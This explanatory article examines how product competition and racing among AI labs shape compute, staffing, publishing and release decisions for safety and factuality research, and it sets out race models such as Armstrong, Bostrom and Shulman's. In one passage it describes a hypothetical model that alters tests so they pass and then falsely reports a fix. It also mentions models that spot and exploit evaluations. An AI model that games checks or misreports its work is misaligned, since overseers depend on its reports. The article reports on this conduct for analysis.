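# How product competition shapes safety and factuality research at AI labs

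## AI labs, their products and the meaning of a research priority

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains large general-purpose AI models. These models are programs that learn patterns from huge collections of text, images and other data, and can then answer questions, translate, write code and operate other software. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are stand-alone companies. Google DeepMind and the AI groups at Meta and Microsoft are parts of much larger companies. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at the time.

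Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments. Few universities can afford that. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes a decisive shift of AI research towards private laboratories, which have the data, computing power and engineers. So the people who decide how much effort goes into making frontier models safe and truthful mostly work for companies that also sell products.

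### How a model is made and sold

Staff begin by collecting text and other data, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter the rest. Safety work can start at this stage, because it is harder for a model to reproduce dangerous knowledge that its training data never contained.

In pre-training, the next step, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Whenever the model's output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use to customers.

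Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which gives the model a positive signal for good outputs and a negative one for bad outputs. The signal sometimes comes from people's preferences between answers, and for mathematics and code it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Much of the daily work on safety and factuality takes place at this stage, since it largely determines whether a model refuses a dangerous request or admits that it does not know something. Product teams can also ask for a friendlier or more willing assistant at this stage, so developers pursue both sets of goals in the same training runs.

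Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then build the model into a product. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. At this stage, safety staff can add filters to block harmful requests and answers, and factuality staff can connect the model to search or to a database of recent facts.

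A model still takes work and money after its release. Every answer to a customer uses computing power, and staff monitor how people use the product, fix faults and retrain the model. Before any customer gets a new model, the lab also uses it for its own work, a step outsiders rarely see. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. The precautions differ at each stage: closed test environments during research, tests of the model's behaviour and close monitoring once employees use it, and protection against misuse at scale once the public does.

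### Safety, factuality and evaluation

Safety research tries to stop models from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the models act against their developers' intentions. Factuality is the degree to which a model's statements about the world are true and supported by evidence, and factuality research tries to increase it. The best-known failure is the hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. The two fields overlap, and three invented cases help show how they differ.

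Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for a drug dose and it gives a plausible number that is ten times too high. This is a factuality failure, since nobody meant harm and nothing in the model's training aimed to deceive her. Better sources, or training that rewards the model for declining to answer when it is unsure, might prevent it.

If someone asks an AI model how to make a chemical weapon and gets correct instructions, the answer is a safety failure because it enables misuse, even though every sentence is true. Making the answer more accurate would make it worse. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

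In the third case, a lab gives a model the job of repairing a program and running the tests. The model alters the tests so that they pass, then reports that it has repaired the program. This case belongs to safety research, though it is easily mistaken for a factuality problem because the report is false, like the wrong dose. More factual knowledge would not have prevented the false report, because it concerns the model's own conduct. The people supervising the model depend on such reports to find out whether it did what they asked.

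Safety and factuality failures differ in their cause, and therefore in their remedy. Severity does not separate them, since a factual error about a dose could kill someone. Other classifications group failures differently. Bengio and colleagues, for example, class both fabricated information and loss of human control as malfunctions, which is reasonable for a catalogue of risks but less useful for asking which work a company will pay for.

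An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed, published evaluation on which models are compared by score. Both safety and factuality research use evaluations. A lab can test whether a model knows the right dose, whether it gives weapons advice, or whether it reports honestly on a task. Evaluations measure faults but do not fix them, and the measurements are imperfect. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards. They add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A lab that wants trustworthy results therefore has to put research effort into its tests as well as its models.

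### Product competition and the race for capability

Product competition is rivalry for users, customers and revenue. The capability race is rivalry to build the first model that can do something new, whether or not anyone is yet paying for it. The two are distinct, though people often call both "the AI race", and they feed each other. Revenue pays for chips, and users supply information that improves models. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, made the second point in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a syndicated Washington Post report. He said OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but the company had spent two years collecting human feedback on its models' answers.

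In December 2025, just after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken its rivals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", an internal emergency. In a memo described by Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI would release a reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in the company's own evaluations, but acknowledged that ChatGPT still needed major improvements. The evaluations were internal, and a chief executive rallying his staff has reasons to sound confident. If the results were right, OpenAI was about to lead on capability while its product was in trouble. A company in that position can face strong pressure to move staff to whatever work keeps subscribers, even when it is doing well on capability.

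The distinction matters for safety and factuality because the two rivalries affect different parts of the work. The capability race most affects pre-training and experiments with new methods. Product competition most affects post-training, the release date and the cost of serving customers, and much factuality work is done at those stages. It may also reward some of that work, since customers who catch a chatbot inventing things can switch to a competitor.

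### Four signs of a priority

In early 2023, Google told a group of its AI staff to "prioritize" building an answer to ChatGPT, according to an internal memo that CNBC obtained and Fortune (2023) cited. When a lab prioritises a project, it gives that project things that other projects then go without. Four of these can in principle be observed: compute, staff, permission to publish and authority to delay a release.

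Compute, short for computing power, is the scarcest resource in many labs. A chip that is answering a customer's question cannot run an experiment at the same time, so research compute, the part used for research instead of paying customers, always competes with sales. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents (AI programs that write and run code) for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. An unnamed Google engineer told Fortune (2026) that the company usually responded to underperformance with "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities".

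Outsiders can see staffing more easily, since employees have job titles and sometimes talk to reporters. But headcount can mislead, because a lab may keep its safety team at full strength and then assign it to work on a product launch or give it no say in decisions. Timnit Gebru helped to lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her over a paper criticising large language models. She told the Post that people who warned of harms had never had power there, and that "if we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

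Permission to publish matters because researchers build careers on papers and because outsiders, including other labs, can check and reuse only what they can read. Refusing permission can protect a product. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* summarises a Financial Times report in which former DeepMind researchers said that the lab had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. The latter suggests that self-promotion was not the only motive. At OpenAI, the dispute over what researchers may share extends to informal contact with outsiders. The company fired three safety researchers in 2026 after an inquiry into information it suspected them of passing to an external safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*,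 a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI says that they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

Authority to delay a model is the strongest sign that a lab treats safety as a priority, because a delay costs the lab money on a known date. Many labs now publish a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab continues training or releases it. How much a framework matters depends on who can invoke its rules and whether anyone can overrule them. OpenAI says it reviews safety before a model moves from one stage to the next, and that the reviewers include an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee.

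Anthropic recently showed two signs of a research priority at once, a delayed model and reassigned staff. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic gave up time in the race to build more capable models, but its existing Claude models stayed on sale throughout, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. All of this rests on Amodei's own account, though outsiders can at least check the date of the next model against it.

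The list omits companies' stated values because they hardly vary. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In 2023 a Google spokesman said that "Responsible AI remains a top priority at the company". Both men may well have meant what they said, but a lab can make the same statement whether it is moving resources into safety or out of it, so readers cannot infer from the statement which is happening.

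A promise is more informative when it is specific enough for others to check whether it was kept. Google had made commitments on safety reporting to the United States government and at international summits. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, apparently violating those commitments. Unlike the spokesman's statement, the missing report is evidence about Google's priorities.

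Outsiders can't see any of the four signs clearly. Bengio and colleagues find that the public knows little about how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and tested, and least about those that companies use only internally. Most of the information that does become public comes from company statements, which tend to flatter the company, and from leaks, usually by people with a grievance.

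### Before and after ChatGPT

Until late 2022 the big technology firms kept much of their AI research at some distance from their products. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, ran his department "like a university", according to a Washington Post report of May 2023, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. An earlier Google paper introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other leading models. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, was even further removed from products. "The early premise was that you'd only be researching," a person told Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups. DeepMind's founders also tried to separate from Google. According to the biographer Sebastian Mallaby in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), they secured a $1 billion pledge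 from the investor Reid Hoffman towards the lab's independence, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let them go.

These firms also had chatbots but were slow to release them. Google gave the public little access to LaMDA, its conversational model. Meta released Blenderbot in August 2022 to little excitement, and the company's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said it was boring "because it was made safe". That November, Meta withdrew Galactica, a tool for summarising science, after three days of criticism over inaccurate and sometimes biased answers.

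OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month. It also routinely made factual errors, and it had more than a million users within five days. Google's management declared a code red of its own. Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times in December 2022, based on a memo and an audio recording, that Google had reassigned teams in research and in Trust and Safety, which handles harmful uses of its services, to develop and release AI products. The company also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms. In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, Dean told his staff that they could share papers only after the work had become a product, because OpenAI had been keeping up with Google by reading its papers.

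Google worried about accuracy and bias, as Axios' *Tech giants rush to put chatbot to work* (2023) recounts, but it also had a search business to protect. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and a chatbot that answers a question outright gives people less reason to click on an advertisement. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had by then left Google to start a rival company, told the Post that the big firms had not been cautious at all, only unwilling to undermine their existing revenue. Gebru similarly thought that Google had lacked a business reason to risk its reputation, and that ChatGPT might have given it one.

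Both are critics, and one was a competitor, but their reading explains the speed of the change better than the alternative does. Chatbots had the same known faults in January 2023 as in October 2022, while Google had much more to lose by holding one back. In April it merged Google Brain, the research group that Dean had run, with DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the aim was to "accelerate our progress in AI".

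## How much computing power, staff and publishing room safety research gets

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged computing power to superintelligence alignment, which is research on keeping human control of AI systems much more capable than people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) records that OpenAI promised, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured up to that date. People often misremember the pledge as a fifth of all the company's compute.

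A share of the compute secured by a particular day is a fixed amount, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the total as the company buys more chips. If a lab's compute quadruples in a year, 20% of the old total is only 5% of the new total. The four-year term also leaves the timing open. OpenAI could have kept to the wording by giving safety researchers very little at first and a great deal in 2026 and 2027.

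The team that was to use the compute lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, said when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI closed the team the same month. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that its compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. These accounts come from insiders, and only OpenAI's usage records could confirm how much compute the team received.

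### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's spending is easier to study because the company wants to sell shares to the public, and American law requires it to file a prospectus first. It filed one, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The document is still preliminary, and its cover carries a notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy. But investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so the figures deserve more trust than most of what labs publish about themselves.

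In the prospectus, as Gan quotes it, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that one unit can stand in for another, and says it directs this pool among research, model development, customers and its own internal use. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic qualifies this by warning that some of its leased or dedicated equipment might be poorly suited to its needs. It does not disclose how it decides the split, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D, not serving customers* (2026), but its accounts show the most that could have gone to paying customers. The table gives the amounts that Tom's Hardware took or estimated from the filing.

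| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Paying customers' share, at most | 44% | 27% |

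Gan calculates that at least 73% of the spending in the first half of 2026 was not for paying customers. The amounts in the table match this, since $2.38 billion is 27% of $8.95 billion. For all of 2025, Gan puts the customers' share at no more than 38%, which leaves at least 62% for everything else.

The 73% includes free use of Claude and Anthropic employees' use of it for their own work, so it is not a research budget. Excluding free use lowers the figure to about 66%, which still includes internal use. The percentages also measure spending, and a dollar does not always buy the same amount of computing. Sacra, an investment-research site, reports that Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half, and that $5 billion of the compute it bought was short-term capacity at a higher price.

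Even so, the split is surprising, because Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, yet most of its compute spending went to uses other than serving customers. Research was still under commercial pressure, and much of that compute went into developing future products. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive.

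The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which drew on Reuters' reading of the September draft, reported that Anthropic had not disclosed its spending on safety research. The company did say that the returns on that spending were unclear, and that safety competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the October version lists serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing as the three main costs. Safety research is presumably part of research and development, but the breakdown gives no separate figure for it.

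### Six percent of research compute

A month before the filing, Anthropic published a safety figure on its website. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes statistics that all labs could report, including how they allocate compute. From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The share was about 12% in the part of that research driven by AI systems.

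Anthropic chose the week the estimates cover and decided what counted as safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company calls the estimates conservative. Journalists have also described the numbers differently. Ghaffary's syndicated Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says the 6% to 12% went to "safety monitoring", which would be a narrower category than safety work. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor metrics like these, but until they do, the public must rely on the company's own account.

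If that July week was typical, and if all $5.93 billion of training, research and internal use counted as research and development, safety work used roughly $360 million of compute in the first half of 2026. That is 4% of the total, compared with as much as 27% for paying customers. Both assumptions are uncertain. Employees' routine use of Claude probably does not count as research, which would make the amount smaller, but the amount would be larger if the estimate of the safety share was conservative.

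Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and other scientists that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, but it covers only compute, while the proposal concerned whole budgets. Anthropic points out that some safety research needs a lot of thought but little compute. A researcher might spend a month designing a test of whether a model lies about its own work, then run it in an afternoon. Capability research includes the big training runs, so its share will look larger when measured in compute than in people.

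### Who would give up the compute

A lab that wants to give safety research a larger share of its compute has to take that compute from customers or from capability research. In a working paper, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks which would harm customers less. Gan imagines a regulator who wants to minimize the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI, but who may take only a limited amount of service away from customers and delay new capabilities by no more than a year.

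In Gan's model, a lab starts by giving 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If extra compute for safety research comes from the customers' share, their service suffers immediately but new models arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models. Gan assumes that progress rises with the square root of research compute, so halving capability research's share slows progress only to 71% of its former pace. Near the starting split, moving one percentage point of the lab's compute out of capability research delays the end of an 18-month period of rapid progress by about three days.

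Gan finds that whether a lab should take extra safety compute from capability research or from customers depends partly on how much research it already does. When capability research has a large share of compute, losing one percentage point barely slows it, while customers have little compute left and are hurt more by each further cut. Under the paper's main assumptions, if research has more than 64% of compute, the extra safety compute should come from capability research, even if customers could later use all the compute that finished research would free.

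Gan concludes that Anthropic passed the 64% tipping point between 2025, when at least 62% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and the first half of 2026, when at least 73% did. Gan acknowledges that this conclusion is fragile, because those figures include free users and internal use as well as research. Excluding free users lowers the 2026 minimum to 66%, so a small amount of routine internal use could put the true research share below 64%. The tipping point also shifts considerably when Gan changes the assumption about how much customers value additional service.

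Applying this to a company acting alone is a larger difficulty, because Gan models one regulated lab and uses a limit on delay to stand in for its rivals. A real lab that cuts service may lose customers to a competitor, and one that slows its research may lose its lead. Neither loss is quite the same as the loss to customers that Gan measures. Still, the model shows why a promise of "more compute for safety" is incomplete. The company also needs to say where the compute will come from, so that the public knows where it is prepared to do worse against its rivals.

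### Asking for compute at OpenAI

Company totals are a poor guide to whether a particular researcher can run an experiment. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report syndicated in The Irish Times in February 2026. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Several people close to OpenAI said that executives had often refused requests from researchers who worked on anything else, or had granted too little compute to show whether an idea worked.

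Teams working on the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because their projects seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. One former senior employee said that people outside the main projects "always felt like a second-class citizen". Another blamed competition, describing a "cut-throat race" in which companies want to have the best model every quarter.

The best-documented case is more ambiguous. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to work on continuous learning, in which models keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and that he ended up in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Others familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach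 and thought the company's existing designs more promising. A chief scientist with that view might have turned down the same request even in a lab with no products.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this general picture, saying that long-term, foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects not tied to any one product. Outside estimates collected by Gan put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but only about half in 2025. If the 2025 estimate is right, foundational research is very unlikely to have had a majority of the compute that year, because research and development also includes work on models about to go on sale. Chen may have been defining foundational research broadly, or the estimate may be too low, but he gave no figures that would allow a check.

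None of this directly shows that OpenAI refused computing power to safety researchers. The complaints came from people working outside language models, while much safety research is about language models and may have been favoured. The article does mention one person whose work was close to safety, Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy and left for Anthropic. Two people familiar with her departure said that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She did not comment, and nobody quoted in the article said that she had lacked computing power.

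### Counting people and papers

Staff figures, like compute figures, lack a total. Amodei announced the transfer of more than 100 employees to safety projects in November 2026, but without a total we can't tell how large an increase that was. An extra 100 people would double a safety group of 100 but enlarge a group of 1,000 by only a tenth. Job titles don't help much either, because an engineer who trains a model both to refuse weapons questions and to write better code could be counted as safety staff, product staff or both.

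Anyone can count published papers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a post on an online forum, examines the share of the leading companies' publications that is about safety. The main result is a clear downward trend for Anthropic, which the author had not expected. The author concludes that the company's reputation for safety mostly dates from around 2023.

The author also cautions that Anthropic's safety research might have stayed the same while the people who build products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, started to publish more. A count of publications is better evidence of what a company wants to talk about than of what its employees work on. If a lab publishes 20 safety papers and 20 others a year, then raises the others to 60, the safety share drops from half to a quarter even though nobody has stopped doing safety research.

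Some safety work also produces no papers by its nature, so a count of papers misses it. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Anthropic says an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated checks, and staff look at about 50 of the most serious. Building and running these systems takes engineers and compute, and may prevent more harm this year than a published study would.

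### Permission to publish

Companies can also publish fewer papers without doing less research. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" work about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. A person close to the lab said that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the new rules spared researchers from spending time on papers that would never be approved.

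An embargo can make a paper count misleading even if the lab eventually publishes everything. A group that finishes ten papers a month and starts holding each one for six months will publish nothing for half a year, then go back to ten a month. An outsider who counted papers during those six months would conclude that research had collapsed. Former DeepMind researchers also described permanent refusals to publish, which keep the work out of every count.

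Refusals to publish are especially damaging to safety and factuality research, because papers in these fields often report a fault in a company's product. A company has a commercial reason to publish methods that work and withhold tests that its own model fails. If its internal reviewers follow those incentives even slightly, the published research will make models look safer and more accurate than they are, and counting papers will not reveal this bias.

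A dispute at OpenAI concerned this kind of selection in economics research. The economist Tom Cunningham left the company's economic research team in 2025, suggesting that OpenAI was moving away from impartial research and towards work that promoted it. Wired first reported his departure. Replying to the Financial Times, Chen defended OpenAI's commitment to long-term research but did not address economics. The complaint there was about which findings the company wanted, so a larger research budget would not resolve it.

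Secrecy causes problems even when the research continues. Chesterman and Loy argue that as frontier models become more proprietary and opaque, universities find it harder to question or reproduce the systems that science increasingly relies on. A safety result kept inside one company may still protect its customers, but a competitor whose model has the same fault may have to discover it independently.

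## The argument that racing between labs reduces safety effort

Suppose two labs would each like three more months to test a new model. If both wait, neither gains an advantage, but if only one waits, the other takes its customers. Both therefore release now and test less than either wanted. This is the argument that racing reduces safety effort, and it has four premises: safety effort takes time or money, the first lab to release gains something valuable, people outside the lab bear part of any harm a model does, and no lab can make its rivals wait.

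If all four are true, each lab does less for safety than it would if the labs decided together. That gap can widen even while safety spending rises. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees to safety projects therefore doesn't refute the argument, since the company might have moved 500 if OpenAI and Google had been required to do the same.

### The premises and the objections to them

A lab that delays a finished model for extra testing earns nothing from it in the meantime, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the lab may also lose market share to less cautious competitors. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early mathematical model of the race, safe developers bear a cost that unsafe developers avoid, and they also move more slowly. The argument holds as long as there is some safety work that customers won't pay for. Safety work often does improve the product,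 and customers will pay for a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files. But a lab that spends weeks testing whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus gets little back from customers who use the model to write emails.

The benefit of being first is less clear. ChatGPT's early start did not stop Google from overtaking it with Gemini 3 three years later, and going first can also mean making expensive mistakes that rivals then avoid. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms deploy too early when there is an advantage in being first, but may also deploy too late because they wait to learn from a rival's experience. They are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar, as those behind the leading chatbots probably are. A lab that hopes to raise money next quarter has a reason to hurry even if it expects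 to hold the lead for only three months.

Some harms from AI fall on outsiders rather than the lab. A person whose face appears in a fake intimate image suffers psychological and social harm that the company behind the image generator does not bear. The harms people fear most could also fall on the lab itself. An AI system that escaped control and killed everyone would kill the lab's own staff and shareholders, so even a selfish lab should want to prevent that. But holding back may not protect a lab if a rival is about to run the same risk. The cautious lab would still face the catastrophe, and it would give up its chance of winning the race. Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago said in an article by her school, UChicago Harris (2026), that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

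In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange as the starting point for its model.

Competition law is one obstacle to cooperation among labs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that regulators might treat such cooperation as an unlawful restriction of output or an exchange of sensitive information. Even an unfounded fear of investigation can deter companies, and in 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to clarify what the law allows. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and help it, but only if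 that project shares OpenAI's values, is safety-conscious and is close to building human-level AI first.

However, firms may not need a contract to hold back. If two firms can watch each other, both may hold back because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. This is a serious objection to the whole argument, and two of the 2026 models discussed below cover the conditions under which such restraint lasts.

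### Customers, courts and regulators

The market, liability law and regulation lead ordinary companies to sell fairly safe products without agreeing with their competitors to do so. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) argues that, despite these forces, competition can lead AI companies to invest too little in safety.

Customers reward safety when they can observe it and when they are the ones at risk. A hospital that catches a chatbot inventing drug doses will cancel its subscription. But the hospital can't tell whether the model would help a stranger plan an attack, and the hospital would probably not be the victim.

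Liability law can protect strangers if they can show who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. If a fraudster uses four companies' models to cheat thousands of people out of small sums, hardly any victims will sue, and those who do will struggle to show which company is responsible. The threat of a lawsuit also only partly deters very large harms, because a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay $10 trillion in damages.

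A regulator can set a rule before anyone gets hurt and apply it to every competitor. But the regulator has to know what to require, and labs know far more than outsiders about their newest models. If the rule covers only some competitors, they still face pressure from the others.

Where all three forces are weak, Askell and her co-authors see a collective action problem. In a passage that Felstead quotes, they write that cooperation would benefit everyone, but each participant expects to gain by defecting. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though Bengio and colleagues find little evidence so far on whether such measures work in the long run.

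### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the argument as a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

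Once a team wins, only its safety level affects the outcome. A level of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the project succeeds and a 30% chance that it causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, the team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own.

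Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to the team and losing is worth nothing, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. The cut also makes a disaster one percentage point more likely in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005.

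The cut therefore raises the team's expected payoff, and the same is true for its rival. Both teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where a further cut would add 0.005 to a team's expected payoff and take 0.005 away. Neither can then do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster at this point is 50%. Each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety, because each would still have won half the time.

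With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time anyway, so its expected loss from the same cut is 0.002 instead of 0.005. Safety falls to 0.2. Lower enmity raises safety, because a team that minds losing less has less reason to take risks. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas, again with capabilities between 0 and 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
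|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Surprisingly, information makes disaster more likely in the model. When every team's capability is known to all, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead. With two teams of random capability, the lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster is two thirds. When no team knows any capability, including its own, a weak team doesn't realise that it would need to cut safety to win.

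Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger falls when capability varies more between teams, because skimping on safety then gains a team relatively little. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the two ignorant teams would choose complete safety even at an enmity of 1. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also reduce the danger if capability matters enough, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

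As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model assumes that a disaster affects every firm equally. In *To regulate or not*, the risk falls only on the developer that took it, which weakens the case for a common rule. Real AI harms include both kinds. A badly tested model may damage its maker's reputation and nobody else's, while a loss of control could affect everyone.

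### Three labs and a common rule

The 2013 model does not include dates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster labs move when they race. Three labs each choose how much compute to put into capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's share of compute for safety research is fixed at 5%. In Gan's main case, a slower takeoff is safer because more safety knowledge accumulates before the most dangerous models arrive.

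When the three labs race, they put 50% of their compute into capability research and complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that sets the same research share for all three, chosen for their joint benefit, cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute. This lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the rule can delay the takeoff by at most a year, the chance is still 47%.

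To explain the difference, Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Gan measures danger in points of cumulative hazard, which for small risks are close to percentage points of probability. Under the common rule, the delay must remove 0.25 points to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two labs bear the rest, so the figure triples to 0.75. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 points, because each month of delay lowers a lab's odds of winning and raises its rivals' odds. The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

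The share of the catastrophe risk that comes from the contest rather than the shared hazard depends on which one Gan removes first. If a lottery awards the prize, so that speed no longer helps, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 12%, which is over nine tenths of the improvement from a common rule. If each lab instead first has to count all the danger from its own research while the contest continues, the chance drops to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The order matters because each force multiplies the other, so a lab that ignores two thirds of the harm gives the prize three times as much weight. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the improvement, but only 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

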